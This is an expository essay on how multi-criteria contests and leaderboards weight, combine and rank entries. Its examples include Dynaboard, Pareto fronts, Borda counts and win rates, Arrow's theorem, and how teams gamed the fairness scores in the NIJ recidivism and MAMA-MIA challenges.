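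It is also unclear whose judgement should count. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to decide how to assess a credit-rating system, including which groups to protect, which measure to use and how much unfairness to tolerate. They tended to set strict limits, but the limits varied from person to person. In *The Last Vote* (2025), seven groups, from regulators to affected communities, each propose weights. A formula then sets how much each group's proposal counts, based on factors such as the group's expertise and how strongly the system affects it. This doesn't settle whose judgement should count, because someone still has to decide how much expertise matters relative to being affected.

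*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) discusses a more modest role for stakeholders' preferences, which is mainly to rule out unacceptable systems. In a contest, their limits would become gates that every entry must pass. Stakeholders would need to agree on much less than if they had to choose a full set of weights, but if every participant's strictest limit became a gate, no entry might pass.

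Weights can also be estimated from people's decisions. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) suggests recording which AI-written documents bankers accept or reject, then estimating how strongly each of seven qualities influences their decisions. These weights would reflect real choices, including any bad habits of the bankers making them. The paper's own headline score uses equal weights.

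### Dynaboard and the going rate

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose letting users set the weights, which avoids choosing one rate for everybody. Needs differ even within translation, where Santy and Bhattacharya describe uses that call for a small model, a fast one or one that offers varied suggestions.

Dynaboard, a leaderboard for language models that Facebook AI and Stanford researchers launched in 2021, let users set the weights and re-ranked the models as they did so. It still needed a default ranking, and Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, derived it from the models themselves. Besides performance, they measured speed, memory use, robustness and fairness. Their fairness score was the share of predictions that stayed the same when a program swapped pronouns or names in the text, such as "James" for "Jamal". They computed the default score, the Dynascore, like this:

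1. Turn every measure so that higher is better. Memory used, for example, becomes memory saved out of 16 gigabytes.
2. Sort the models by performance. For each pair of neighbours, divide the difference in the other measure by the difference in performance, ignoring the sign.
3. Average these ratios. The result is the going rate, the amount of the other measure that corresponds to one point of performance.
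4. Divide every model's value on that measure by the going rate, which converts it into points of performance.
5. Take a weighted average, with half the weight on performance and an eighth on each of the other four.

Their results for classifying the sentiment of texts show how the rate for fairness comes about.

| Model | Performance | Fairness | Ratio to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 94.08 | 0.09 |
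| RoBERTa | 73.74 | 93.87 | 0.80 |
| T5 | 73.20 | 93.44 | 0.04 |
| ALBERT | 70.61 | 93.34 | 0.08 |
| BERT | 68.71 | 93.49 | 0.97 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 78.52 | 1.24 |
| Majority baseline | 35.93 | 100.00 | – |

The ratios average 0.54, so a point of fairness is worth about 1.9 points of performance, or 0.5 once the default weights apply. Hardly anyone would use the two weakest models, FastText and a baseline that gives every text the most common label, but this value depends heavily on them. Without them, the average ratio is 0.25, and a point of fairness is worth twice as much for all the other models.

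The method also assumes a trade-off that is mostly absent from this table. In four of the six pairs, the more accurate model is also the fairer one. Ma and colleagues handle such cases by assuming that the better model could have exchanged its extra fairness for performance at the same ratio, and they call the result only an estimate. Oddly, a measure is also worth more when the models differ less on it. If all the models were equally fair, the going rate would be zero and the value of fairness infinite. Ma and colleagues accept this because they think it would show that developers won't sacrifice any fairness for performance. Equal scores could equally mean that the test is too easy to reveal differences between the models.

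The deeper objection is that the rate at which existing models trade accuracy for fairness doesn't show how much accuracy a gain in fairness should be worth. In economics, the rate at which buyers would swap two goods can differ from the rate at which producers can switch from making one to making the other. Prices tend to bring the two rates together, but a leaderboard has no prices. The differences between models reflect what developers knew how to build and what earlier leaderboards rewarded, which was mainly accuracy. If developers had neglected fairness for years, the Dynascore would carry that neglect into the default ranking.

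Ma and colleagues present the rates as a starting point for users to adjust. Their default weights already partly override the rates because, they warn, equal weights could let useless models rank high by being fast and small. Adjusting the weights works as intended. When they moved weight to speed and memory, FastText rose from last place to third, ahead of T5, which uses a lot of memory. But any developer can find weights that favor its own model, so user-chosen weights are better suited to picking a model than to awarding a prize.

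### Finding out what depends on the weights

Since no method yields weights that everyone must accept, an organiser should check which results stay the same when the weights change. Among the four entries in the earlier table, D and E can never win, because F is better than D on both criteria and G matches E on accuracy and beats it on fairness. Between F and G, G wins if accuracy has less than 77% of the weight, and F wins above that. The organiser therefore only has to decide whether 0.01 of accuracy is worth more than 0.033 of fairness. A rough answer may be enough. If the jury thinks 0.01 of accuracy is worth between 0.01 and 0.03 of fairness, it can choose G. If its range is 0.02 to 0.05, either entry could win, and the organiser could split the prize.

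With three criteria, a program can try every combination of weights. For entries A, B and C from the earlier example, C wins a weighted sum under about 60% of all combinations, A under 21% and B under 19%. These shares are not the chances that each entry is best, since they count a 2% weight on accuracy as just as reasonable as a 50% weight. The weights at which the winner changes are more informative. C, which is barely more accurate than guessing, can win only if accuracy has less than 41% of the weight. Anyone who gives accuracy more than that can ignore C and choose between A and B.

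Some published rankings change little when the scoring method changes. *FinTrace* dropped each of its nine measures in turn, changed the balance between judged and computed measures, and replaced the average with the median. The top three of its 13 models never changed. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on investment bankers' work, replaced its scale of importance with three others and tripled the weight of each category in turn, and the ranking was fairly stable. In both cases, some models may be better at nearly everything, which would make the weights unimportant.

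Rankings are less stable when the criteria favour different models. In *How Robust are Model Rankings*, Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) re-scored ten models that classify film reviews, giving some test examples more weight than others. When they emphasised examples unlike the training data, nine of the ten models changed places from the accuracy ranking. When they emphasised examples that simple models couldn't solve through superficial clues, eight did. Weighting by the models' own confidence moved six, each by one place. Organisers who weighted examples in these ways could still name a winner, but they should explain to entrants why they emphasised one kind of example over another.

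## Can a leaderboard avoid setting weights?

An organiser can rank entries without stating any weights. One method discards only the entries that a rival matches or beats on every criterion. Another ranks the entries on each criterion separately and then combines the ranks, so accuracy and fairness don't need a common scale. But if the contest has to name one winner, either method implicitly weights the criteria, usually in a way that entrants are less likely to notice.

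### Pareto fronts

One entry dominates another if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of entries that no other entry dominates. Suppose five entries identify animals in photographs, and robustness is again the share of predictions that stay the same when the organiser blurs the images.

| Entry | Accuracy | Robustness | On the front? |
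|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.90 | 0.50 | Yes |
| J | 0.68 | 0.68 | Yes |
| K | 0.50 | 0.90 | Yes |
| L | 0.85 | 0.50 | No, H dominates it |
| M | 0.60 | 0.65 | No, J dominates it |

A user who cares only about these two criteria has no reason to choose L or M. The choice between H, J and K depends on what the user needs.

A weighted sum would never rank J first. With a weight of w on accuracy, H scores 0.5 + 0.4w, K scores 0.9 − 0.4w, and J always scores 0.68. H and K both score 0.70 at w = 0.5, and at any other weight one of them scores more. On a chart, J lies below the straight line between H and K. J would therefore never come first on a leaderboard like Dynaboard, where users adjust the weights of a sum, although someone who wants a balanced model might prefer it. The geometric mean ranks J first, with 0.68 against 0.67 for H and K, and a chart of the front shows J to everyone.

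Pareto fronts also give developers a reason to publish small models. Santy and Bhattacharya point out that even ALBERT, a language model designed to be compact, came with a much larger version to compete on leaderboards. If size were one of the criteria, the compact version could be on the front without being the most accurate model.

### Why fronts get crowded

Suppose 100 entries are ranked by accuracy and also scored on robustness, and the two criteria are unrelated. The entry in place k is on the front only if it is the most robust of the first k, which has probability 1/k. The expected size of the front is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5. The same reasoning gives about 14 entries for three criteria and about 59 for six, the number of attributes in the welding contest. Real criteria are rarely unrelated, and the front is smaller if the same models tend to be good at everything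 and larger if the criteria conflict.

A tiny advantage is enough to keep an entry on the front. If one entry scores 0.800 on accuracy and 0.80 on robustness, a rival with 0.801 and 0.60 is on the front too. On a test set of 1,000 images, the rival's lead in accuracy is one image, and a new sample could easily reverse it. Useless entries can also stay on the front. Entry C from the earlier example is barely more accurate than guessing, but no rival dominates it because it is the most robust and the fairest.

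### Getting from a front to a winner

To deal with tiny advantages, an organiser can set a minimum meaningful difference. Suppose differences of 0.02 or less count as ties, so that an entry dominates another if it is ahead by more than 0.02 on some criterion and behind by more than 0.02 on none. That removes the rival with 0.801. But somebody has to decide that 0.02 of accuracy doesn't matter, which for 10,000 patients means ignoring 200 errors. With three criteria, the rule can even leave the front empty:

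| Entry | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| O | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| P | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

N dominates O because it is 0.04 ahead on accuracy and only 0.02 behind on the rest. In the same way, O dominates P because of its lead on robustness, and P dominates N because of its lead on fairness.

With two criteria, hypervolume is the area of the chart that the entries dominate, measured from a reference point that represents the worst acceptable result. An organiser can rank the entries on the front by the area that each one alone covers. With the reference point at (0, 0), H and K each cover 0.11 alone and J covers 0.032, so J comes last. If the reference point moves to (0.4, 0.4), H and K drop to 0.022 each while J stays at 0.032 and wins. The choice of reference point can therefore decide the winner. Similar entries also score low on this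 measure, and identical ones score zero, because the area they share counts for neither.

An organiser could instead offer several prizes, such as one for the most robust entry with accuracy of at least 0.85 and one for the most accurate entry with robustness of at least 0.85. H and K would win these, and J would get nothing unless the organiser added a prize for the middle of the front. The minimum scores act as gates, and the split of the prize money shows how much the organiser values each region of the front.

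A jury can also choose a winner from the Pareto front. It then makes the value judgement openly, after seeing which combinations of scores are attainable, and it can't pick a dominated entry. But entrants have to build their models without knowing how the jury will weigh the criteria.

### Translation contests that leave the trade-off to users

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a contest for fast, small translation systems and leaves users to decide how much quality to give up for efficiency. That choice "depends upon the application", according to *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Efficient Translation* (Heafield, Zhu and Grundkiewicz, 2021), so the organisers encouraged each team to submit several systems with different trade-offs. Four teams submitted 53 systems in 2021, and five teams submitted 76 in 2022 (Heafield, Zhang and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT 2022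 Shared Task on Efficient Translation*). The organisers separated systems by hardware and by whether they translated text in large batches or one sentence at a time.

A single ranking would have hidden the trade-offs between entries in an earlier machine translation competition. *Findings of the Second Workshop on Neural Machine Translation and Generation* (2018) reports that one team, Marian, tended to form the frontier of speed and accuracy, the set of entries that no other entry beat on both. On graphics processors, the faster but less accurate entries on the frontier used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. On ordinary processors, newer designs based on self-attention were mostly more effective. Another entry, OpenNMT-Tiny, translated much less accurately but needed only 220 megabytes of memory, which could make it the best choice for a small device.

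Teams still looked for something to win. In *The NiuTrans System for the WMT21 Efficiency Task*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021) say their system was the fastest on its track and used the least memory. It translated 247,000 words per second, three times as many as their system of the year before. In *The RoyalFlush System for the WMT 2022 Efficiency Task*, Qin, Jia and colleagues (2022) estimate that their fastest system is 3.1 times as fast as "last year's winner". They could also trade quality for speed by changing a single setting. A team with such a system can fill many neighbouring places on the front, so the number of places it holds is a poor measure of merit.

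A Pareto front also limits what an organiser with a conflict of interest can do. Kenneth Heafield writes on his results page, *Neural Machine Translation Speed*, that he has organised the task since 2020 and that "somewhat corruptly, my group also participates". If he had used a composite score, people could have suspected him of choosing weights that suited his group. An organiser who uses a front can still influence the criteria, the hardware and the test data.

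### Combining ranks

A contest that needs a full ranking can combine ranks instead of scores. There are three common methods:

- **Mean rank:** average each entry's places on the separate criteria. Lower is better.
- **Borda count:** with m entries, give the best on each criterion m − 1 points, the next m − 2 and so on down to 0, then add up the points.
- **Mean win rate:** on each criterion, compute the share of rivals that the entry beats, then average these shares.

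If there are no ties, all three produce the same order, because beating a rival on a criterion adds one Borda point and improves the rank by one place. None of them needs a common scale, so an organiser can combine accuracy with waiting time or an expert's ranking of explanations.

Ranks don't reflect the size of a lead, and the value of a lead depends on who else takes part. Suppose entry Q beats R on accuracy and robustness, and R beats Q on fairness. The Borda count gives an entry one point for each rival it beats on each measure, so with only these two entries, Q wins by 2 to 1. If S and T then enter, and the order is Q, R, S, T on accuracy and robustness and R, S, T, Q on fairness, R beats Q by 7 to 6.

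| Entry | Accuracy points | Robustness points | Fairness points | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

R now wins, although neither Q nor R has changed. R's lead over Q on fairness used to be worth one point and is now worth three, because S and T lie between them. R dominates both newcomers, so R's own team could have produced them by making two slightly worse copies of its entry. The organiser can prevent this trick by ranking only one entry per team or by removing dominated entries before ranking. But undominated newcomers can still reverse the order of two entries.

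HELM, Stanford University's benchmark for language models, made mean win rate widely known. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that HELM adopted it because its tests use different metrics, which are hard to average. In 2025, a newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, used the mean score instead. Its developers objected that win rates depend on which models are included and are too sensitive to small differences in scores. *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, December 2025) also reports mean scores.

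### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining ranks has some such defect. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for benchmarks, with tests as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a rule must produce a complete, consistent ranking of three or more entries from any rankings that the criteria might produce. It cannot meet all of these conditions:

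- **Unanimity:** if one entry beats another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two entries depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- **No dictator:** no single criterion always decides the overall order.

The Borda count fails on independence, as R's victory shows.

The theorem covers only rules that ignore the size of differences, so it does not rule out every fair overall ranking. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that such rules treat a lead of 0.0001 like a lead of 1,000, though order may be the best information available when criteria have no common scale. A weighted sum on fixed scales avoids the theorem's problem because the order of two entries depends only on their own scores, but it needs an exchange rate between criteria. Pareto dominance needs no exchange rate and also meets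 the theorem's three conditions, but it leaves many pairs of entries unranked.

The theorem also requires the rule to cope with every conceivable set of rankings, and real criteria may never produce the troublesome ones. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examine this possibility for pairwise majority, in which one model beats another if it is better on more criteria. This rule satisfies independence but can go round in circles. They found an example in HELM's results for 2023–24 models on questions about formal logic:

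| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length (lower is better for time and length). Each model beats one of the others on two of the three metrics, so a majority vote across metrics produces a cycle with no winner. Searching through combinations of models and metrics, Gordienko and colleagues found such a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. When they used average ranks, they found that in 44 subjects they could reverse the order of two models by adding another model.

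These searches show that problems can arise almost everywhere, but not that they are common. When Gordienko and colleagues tested sets of three to five models with many combinations of metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, against 67% for random rankings. With an odd number of criteria, consistency is guaranteed if the rankings are single-peaked. This means the models can be lined up, for example by size, so that each criterion ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction.

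The 94% is only limited evidence that majority voting would rank entries consistently in a contest on accuracy, robustness and fairness. Majority voting was always consistent with three versions of accuracy, but these versions largely duplicate one another. Consistency fell to 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. If two of three metrics measure nearly the same thing, they usually outvote the third, and the ranking is consistent because one quality decides it.

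When the full ranking is inconsistent, *Beyond Arrow* proposes checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the organiser shortlists the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning tasks, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the original field. Gordienko and colleagues suggest choosing from the shortlist according to the application's priorities, such as accuracy, so this last step still requires a value judgement.

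### How stable are combined rankings?

Zhang and Hardt measured how much small changes can disturb the rankings on seven real benchmarks that average scores. They simulated replacing some of the correct labels in each test with random ones. This leaves the order of the models on that test unchanged but shrinks the differences between them, just as lowering the test's weight would. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tests, the most disruptive combination of replacements they found moved one model across 86% of the ranking. Even when every test kept at least half its original labels, a model could move across 45%. On SuperGLUE, whose tests are more alike, models moved across at most 33% of the ranking without that limit.

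Across these benchmarks, more pairs of models changed places when the tests' rankings of the models differed more, with a correlation of 0.96. Zhang and Hardt also studied 11 benchmarks that use win rates, including HELM's rankings for accuracy, fairness and robustness. They kept the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for models that would reorder the top fifth when added. In over half of these benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the length of the list or more. The correlation with differences between the tests' rankings was weaker here, at 0.61, perhaps because they had to fill in missing scores.

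Zhang and Hardt looked for the worst case, so ordinary changes should disrupt a ranking less. Their result is still a problem for contests with several criteria. Organisers add fairness or robustness because it captures something that accuracy misses, but the resulting disagreement between criteria makes the combined ranking sensitive to changes.

Rankings in medical contests are similarly unstable. Maier-Hein and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, reviewed 150 contests and found that an algorithm's rank generally depended on the test data, the ranking method and the experts who had labelled the images. The order of the calculation can also change the winner. Suppose one entry scores 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20 on three patients and another scores 0.85, 0.85 and 0.80. The second wins by 0.83 to 0.67 if the organiser averages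 the scores and then ranks the entries. The first wins if the organiser ranks the entries on each patient and then averages the ranks, because ranks don't show how badly it did on the third patient.

Pavão compares several rules against seven desirable properties. The mean satisfies five and mean rank only two, but choosing one criterion at random and ignoring the others also satisfies five, so the count alone is a weak reason to prefer a rule. He still recommends mean rank, because in experiments on machine learning benchmarks it gave stable results that carried over well to new tasks. He also suggests weighting the ranks if some criteria clearly matter more. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers a set of voting rules as alternatives to the average score.

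A larger test set can help more than a better ranking rule. When Pavão repeatedly redrew the test examples of a contest, the rankings were unstable below 1,000 examples, and on most datasets they became almost fixed at around 10,000. With more examples, the ranking depends less on which ones were drawn, but this can't resolve a disagreement between criteria.

### Which rule is hardest to rig?

The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can cheat. In their paper on rigging, Gordienko and colleagues counted how many of a benchmark's tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to reach first place. They assumed that training on a test gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else. The table shows the median across all the models they tried to move to first place.

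| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A model that gets a perfect result on a test where it used to do badly gains a lot under the mean score, but under mean win rate it gains only for the rivals it overtakes on that test. Models already near the top need a smaller improvement to reach first place, and their developers have the most to gain. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would lift 14% of the models to first place under the mean score and 5% under mean win rate, though both figures are rough because there are only 22 models.

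Mean win rate thus resists training on the test data but is vulnerable to extra entries, such as the copies of R. The reverse is true of a mean on fixed scales. In a contest with three criteria and free registration, extra entries are probably the greater danger, because there are few tests to train on and anyone can upload a copy under another name. On a benchmark with dozens of public tests and a fixed list of models, developers can train on the tests more easily than they can add rivals, which favours win rates.

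## Can a useless model win a fairness prize?

A model that gives everyone the same answer is useless, but it has no fairness gap, because its error rates are identical in every group. Entries close to this extreme did very well in two contests that scored fairness. In an American contest on predicting rearrest, a team won a fairness prize with forecasts that labelled no woman high-risk. In a European contest on breast cancer, the winning model for predicting response to treatment identified about 1% of the patients who responded.

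### Forecasting rearrest in Georgia

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Department of Justice, ran its Recidivism Forecasting Challenge in 2021. The challenge used records of 25,835 people whom the state of Georgia released on parole between 2013 and 2015. Teams trained their models on 18,028 of them and estimated the probability that each of the other 7,807 would be arrested again. The three rounds covered the first, second and third years after release, and after each round the organisers removed the people who had been rearrested.

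The National Institute of Justice's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, the official rules, divided $723,000 among 114 prizes. Most of the money rewarded accuracy, measured by the Brier score. The remaining $75,000 was for "accounting for racial bias", with $12,500 for first place among men and the same among women in each round. A team submitted one set of forecasts per round, which competed for both kinds of prize. The fairness prizes used this formula, in which FPR is the false positive rate:

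score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black people − FPR for white people|)

To compute the false positive rates, NIJ counted a forecast of 0.5 or more as a prediction of rearrest. It chose false positives because wrongly labelling people high-risk can lead to excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes. NIJ said in the rules that it specified these measures because contestants needed to know how it would score them, and that it was not implying they were the best measures of accuracy or fairness.

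The weak point was the 0.5 threshold. Only about 30% of the people in the training data were rearrested in the first year (31% of the men and 21% of the women), so a sensible model rarely gives anyone a probability above 0.5. A team could lower those few forecasts to 0.4999, the highest value the rules allowed below the threshold. The model would then flag nobody, so both false positive rates would be zero, with no gap between them.

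This capping reduces accuracy only slightly. If a person's true risk is 0.6, lowering the forecast from 0.6 to 0.4999 adds about 0.01 to the expected squared error. If one person in ten has a risk that high and everyone else's is below 0.5, the Brier score rises by only 0.001. The table shows what this meant for men in the first year. The third and fourth rows use the best Brier score in that category, a typical gap and a 0.0015 increase in the Brier score from capping.

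| Forecast | Brier score | Gap | Fairness prize score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone (flags everyone) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 0.311 for everyone (flags no one) | 0.215 | 0 | 0.785 |
| Accurate model, not capped | 0.190 | 0.018 | 0.795 |
| The same model, capped | 0.1915 | 0 | 0.8085 |

The winner scored 0.809. A team that gave every man the average risk would clearly have lost, so this contest did not reward completely uninformative forecasts. But capping a good model's forecasts improved its score whenever doing so removed a gap of more than about 0.002.

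### Two teams that flagged nobody

George Mohler and Michael Porter competed in the contest on team PASDA and also tested the contest's formula. In *A note on the multiplicative fairness score* (Mohler and Porter, 2021), they split NIJ's training data in half and compared ordinary regressions, a machine learning method called gradient boosting and several techniques for narrowing the gap. One technique added a fairness penalty during training, and another lowered forecasts only for Black people whose forecasts were above the threshold.

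All the models had nearly the same Brier score, 0.192 or 0.193, so a model with no gap could score at most about 0.808. The actual scores ranged from 0.787 to 0.808, so the gap caused almost all the differences. Simple capping did at least as well as the more sophisticated methods. Mohler and Porter call the result a trivial solution and point out that in practice a risk score has to identify the people who most need support or other interventions.

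PASDA capped its forecasts for women but not for men. The National Institute of Justice's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results* ranks the team first, third and second in the three fairness rankings for women, and never in the top five for men. Mohler and Porter see this as support for their conclusion, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the two groups differ in size and rearrest rate. The first round gives better evidence. PASDA's Brier score for men was 0.1914, so with no gap the entry would have scored 0.8086. If capping had lowered that score by 0.001 to 0.002, the team would have come third or fourth.

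The most accurate entry for men in that round, from team CrimeFree, also missed the top five for fairness. With a Brier score of 0.190, it must have had a gap of at least 0.4 percentage points. A gap that small was enough to keep it out of the top five because the leading Brier scores were so close, with only 0.0014 between first and fifth place among the large teams.

A third team, MCHawks, was more open about its method. Its members, Giovanni Circo and Andrew Wheeler, explain in *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (2022) that they kept every forecast below 0.5. They call this method "trivial" in the abstract of their journal article, *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*. They had also tried building the fairness score into their model's training, but on new data this did no better than capping the forecasts. In the second round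 they won the small-team accuracy prize for men with a Brier score of 0.1658. Their fairness score was 0.8342, exactly 1 minus the Brier score, so their gap was zero. In the first two rounds they came second both times in the fairness ranking for women, and third and then fifth in the ranking for men.

In *New paper*, a post on his blog, Wheeler concludes that with fairness penalties "you sometimes have to be careful what you wish for". He calculated that capping worsened the team's first-round Brier scores, raising them by about 0.001 to 0.002, and that without it the team would have been third or fourth among the small teams. That increase is no larger than the variation due to chance. When Wheeler repeatedly split the data at random, a single model's Brier score had a standard deviation of about 0.002. He then simulated the top four small teams' results for men, and the actual winner came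 first in only 43% of the simulations.

### A model can pass the test and keep its gap

The forecasts are still useful after capping, because people with higher forecasts are still more likely to be rearrested, apart from the few now tied at 0.4999. A parole agency could therefore use the model with a lower threshold, and might well want to, because a threshold of 0.5 misses most of the people who are rearrested. Circo and Wheeler report that it missed nearly 84% of those rearrested in the second year, while a threshold of 0.35 missed 66%, with a false positive rate of 13%.

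But at 0.35 the capped model flags the same people as the uncapped one, so it has the same racial gap. The contest's score of zero applied only to a threshold at which the model flagged no one, so it did not measure fairness at any threshold an agency might use.

Teams had another reason to cap their forecasts because the measured gap depended heavily on chance. The first-round test set contained about 261 Black women who were not rearrested. One more false alarm among them would raise their false positive rate by 0.004 and could lower the score by 0.003, while only 0.0004 separated first and second place. A team that flagged nobody avoided this risk.

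Circo and Wheeler make the same point with an example that exaggerates it. They imagine a model that flags ten white and ten Black women, and six of the white women and eight of the Black women are rearrested. They describe this as a difference of 20 percentage points in false positive rates. But they divided the false alarms by the number of women flagged, while NIJ divided them by the number who were not rearrested. About 481 white and 261 Black women were not rearrested, so both rates would be about 0.8%, and the gap would be less than 0.1 percentage points.

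### Would adding the penalty have helped?

Soon after the results came out, Wheeler, in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, criticised both the threshold and the multiplication. He and Circo later proposed adding the penalty instead:

score = Brier score + λ × gap (lower is better)

They suggested 0.1 for λ, the weight of the penalty. This would have weakened the incentive to cap, mostly because the weight is small. When the gap is close to zero, NIJ's product behaves almost like a sum in which λ is about 0.8, so a gap of 0.01 worsens the score by 0.008 under NIJ's formula and by 0.001 under theirs. If capping raises the Brier score by 0.0015, it improves the overall score under their formula only when it removes a gap of more than 0.015. The average gap was 0.018 among first-round entries for men that had one, so some teams would still have gained by flagging nobody.

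Moving the threshold would do more. Suppose NIJ had measured the gap at a threshold of 0.2. The average risk is 0.3, so to flag nobody, a team would have to lower its forecasts by at least 0.1 on average. If the forecasts were well calibrated, that would add at least 0.01 to the Brier score, several times the increase from capping at 0.5. Circo and Wheeler suggest measuring the gap at several thresholds and averaging the results, which would also show how the model behaves at thresholds an agency might use.

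NIJ could also have kept the product but measured accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast. A product penalises an uninformative entry heavily only if that entry's performance score is near zero, and here giving every man the average risk earned 0.785. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the entry's Brier score to the reference forecast's, so the reference forecast gets zero. If the reference is the average risk for men, the best entry gets about 0.115. Capping would reduce this to about 0.108, a loss of 6%, and would raise the product only if it removed a gap of more than 0.06.

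### NIJ's reading of the results

NIJ knew that a model could avoid the fairness penalty by flagging nobody. In NIJ's own analysis, *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022) compare the winners with simple forecasts based on average rearrest rates by age, race and gender. They compare accuracy using the Brier skill score, which was not part of the contest's rules. They leave out fairness because every simple forecast was below 0.5, so nobody was flagged and no penalty applied.

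The penalty figures fit the accounts of PASDA and MCHawks. Each of the six fairness rankings had five recognised places, and 15 of these 30 places went to entries with no penalty. In the rankings for women, 11 of 15 did, including all five in the third round. Every recognised entry had a penalty below 0.005. Some may have had no gap even without deliberate capping, especially in the third round, when only about 14% of the women in the training data were rearrested, so forecasts above 0.5 would have been rare.

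The winners' small penalties don't show that fairness improved along with accuracy, although the National Institute of Justice takes them as a sign of this in a public summary. The fairness prizes went to entries with high scores, and a small penalty helped make a score high. Some winners had also removed the penalty by capping, which made their forecasts slightly less accurate.

NIJ later acknowledged a different omission. In *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, White, Rief and colleagues (2025) say that the contest required winners to report any statistical steps they took to improve fairness, but not to discuss why fairness mattered. They call this a mistake that led to less discussion of fairness in the winners' papers. They also conclude that the differences between the winning scores had no practical importance.

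Outside critics went further in *Challenge Accepted?*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union and its New York affiliate. Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) argue that the contest gave people incentives to exploit its metrics. They found that seven of the 26 winning papers questioned the reliability or usefulness of the results. Some of these doubts concerned leakage, meaning that the data contained information from after the time of the forecast. From the second round on, teams could use figures such as how often a person had been tested for drugs, averaged over the whole period of supervision or up to the date of arrest. A parole officer making a forecast would not have this information, so the accuracy in the later rounds may be too high.

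Jegede and colleagues also object to using arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, two people who are equally likely to commit a crime may not be equally likely to be arrested. A model could then have equal false positive rates for arrests but unequal rates for crimes, and no change to the threshold or the formula would fix that.

### Random guessing came fourth

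The MAMA-MIA Challenge, held in 2025, gave fairness much more weight. Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report in *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* that 21 teams from 14 countries took part in the final phase. The teams trained models on breast MRI scans of 1,506 patients in the US, and the organisers tested them on scans from hospitals in Spain, Poland and Lithuania. One task was segmentation, or marking the exact outline of the tumour. The other was to predict from a scan taken before treatment whether chemotherapy would eliminate the cancer. This happened in about 28% of the patients.

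Performance and fairness each made up half of the score in both tasks. For treatment prediction, performance was balanced accuracy. To measure fairness, the organisers grouped patients by age, breast density and menopausal status. For each trait, they calculated the difference between the highest and lowest group's true positive rates, did the same for false positive rates, and added the two differences. The fairness score was 1 minus the average of the three sums.

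The table shows some of the 14 teams that entered this task, together with the organisers' baseline, which guessed at random. The last row is a calculation for an entry that gives every patient the same prediction.

| Place | Entry | Balanced accuracy | Average gap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pimed-lab | 0.496 | 0.115 | 0.691 |
| 2 | FME | 0.541 | 0.212 | 0.664 |
| 3 | AI Strollers | 0.526 | 0.201 | 0.663 |
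| 4 | Random guessing | 0.504 | 0.218 | 0.643 |
| 13 | PM | 0.558 | 0.387 | 0.586 |
| 15 | bigAI | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| – | Same prediction for everyone | 0.500 | 0 | 0.750 |

The winner's balanced accuracy was slightly below chance. It correctly identified 98% of the patients who did not respond but only 1% of those who did, which is one or two people out of about 144. Its AUC was 0.456, so it did not separate patients usefully at other thresholds either. PM had the highest balanced accuracy and was the only team to do significantly better than random guessing (p = 0.014), but it came 13th. Even PM may just have been lucky, because if all 14 teams had been guessing independently, there would have been about an 18% chance that at least one got a result this good.

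An entry that predicted "no response" for everyone would have scored (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and beaten every team. The organisers had foreseen this and declared constant predictions invalid. But a team could still have flagged a single patient and given all the others the same prediction. If that patient belonged to the larger groups, the gaps between groups would have been a few percentage points at most, and the entry would have scored about 0.74.

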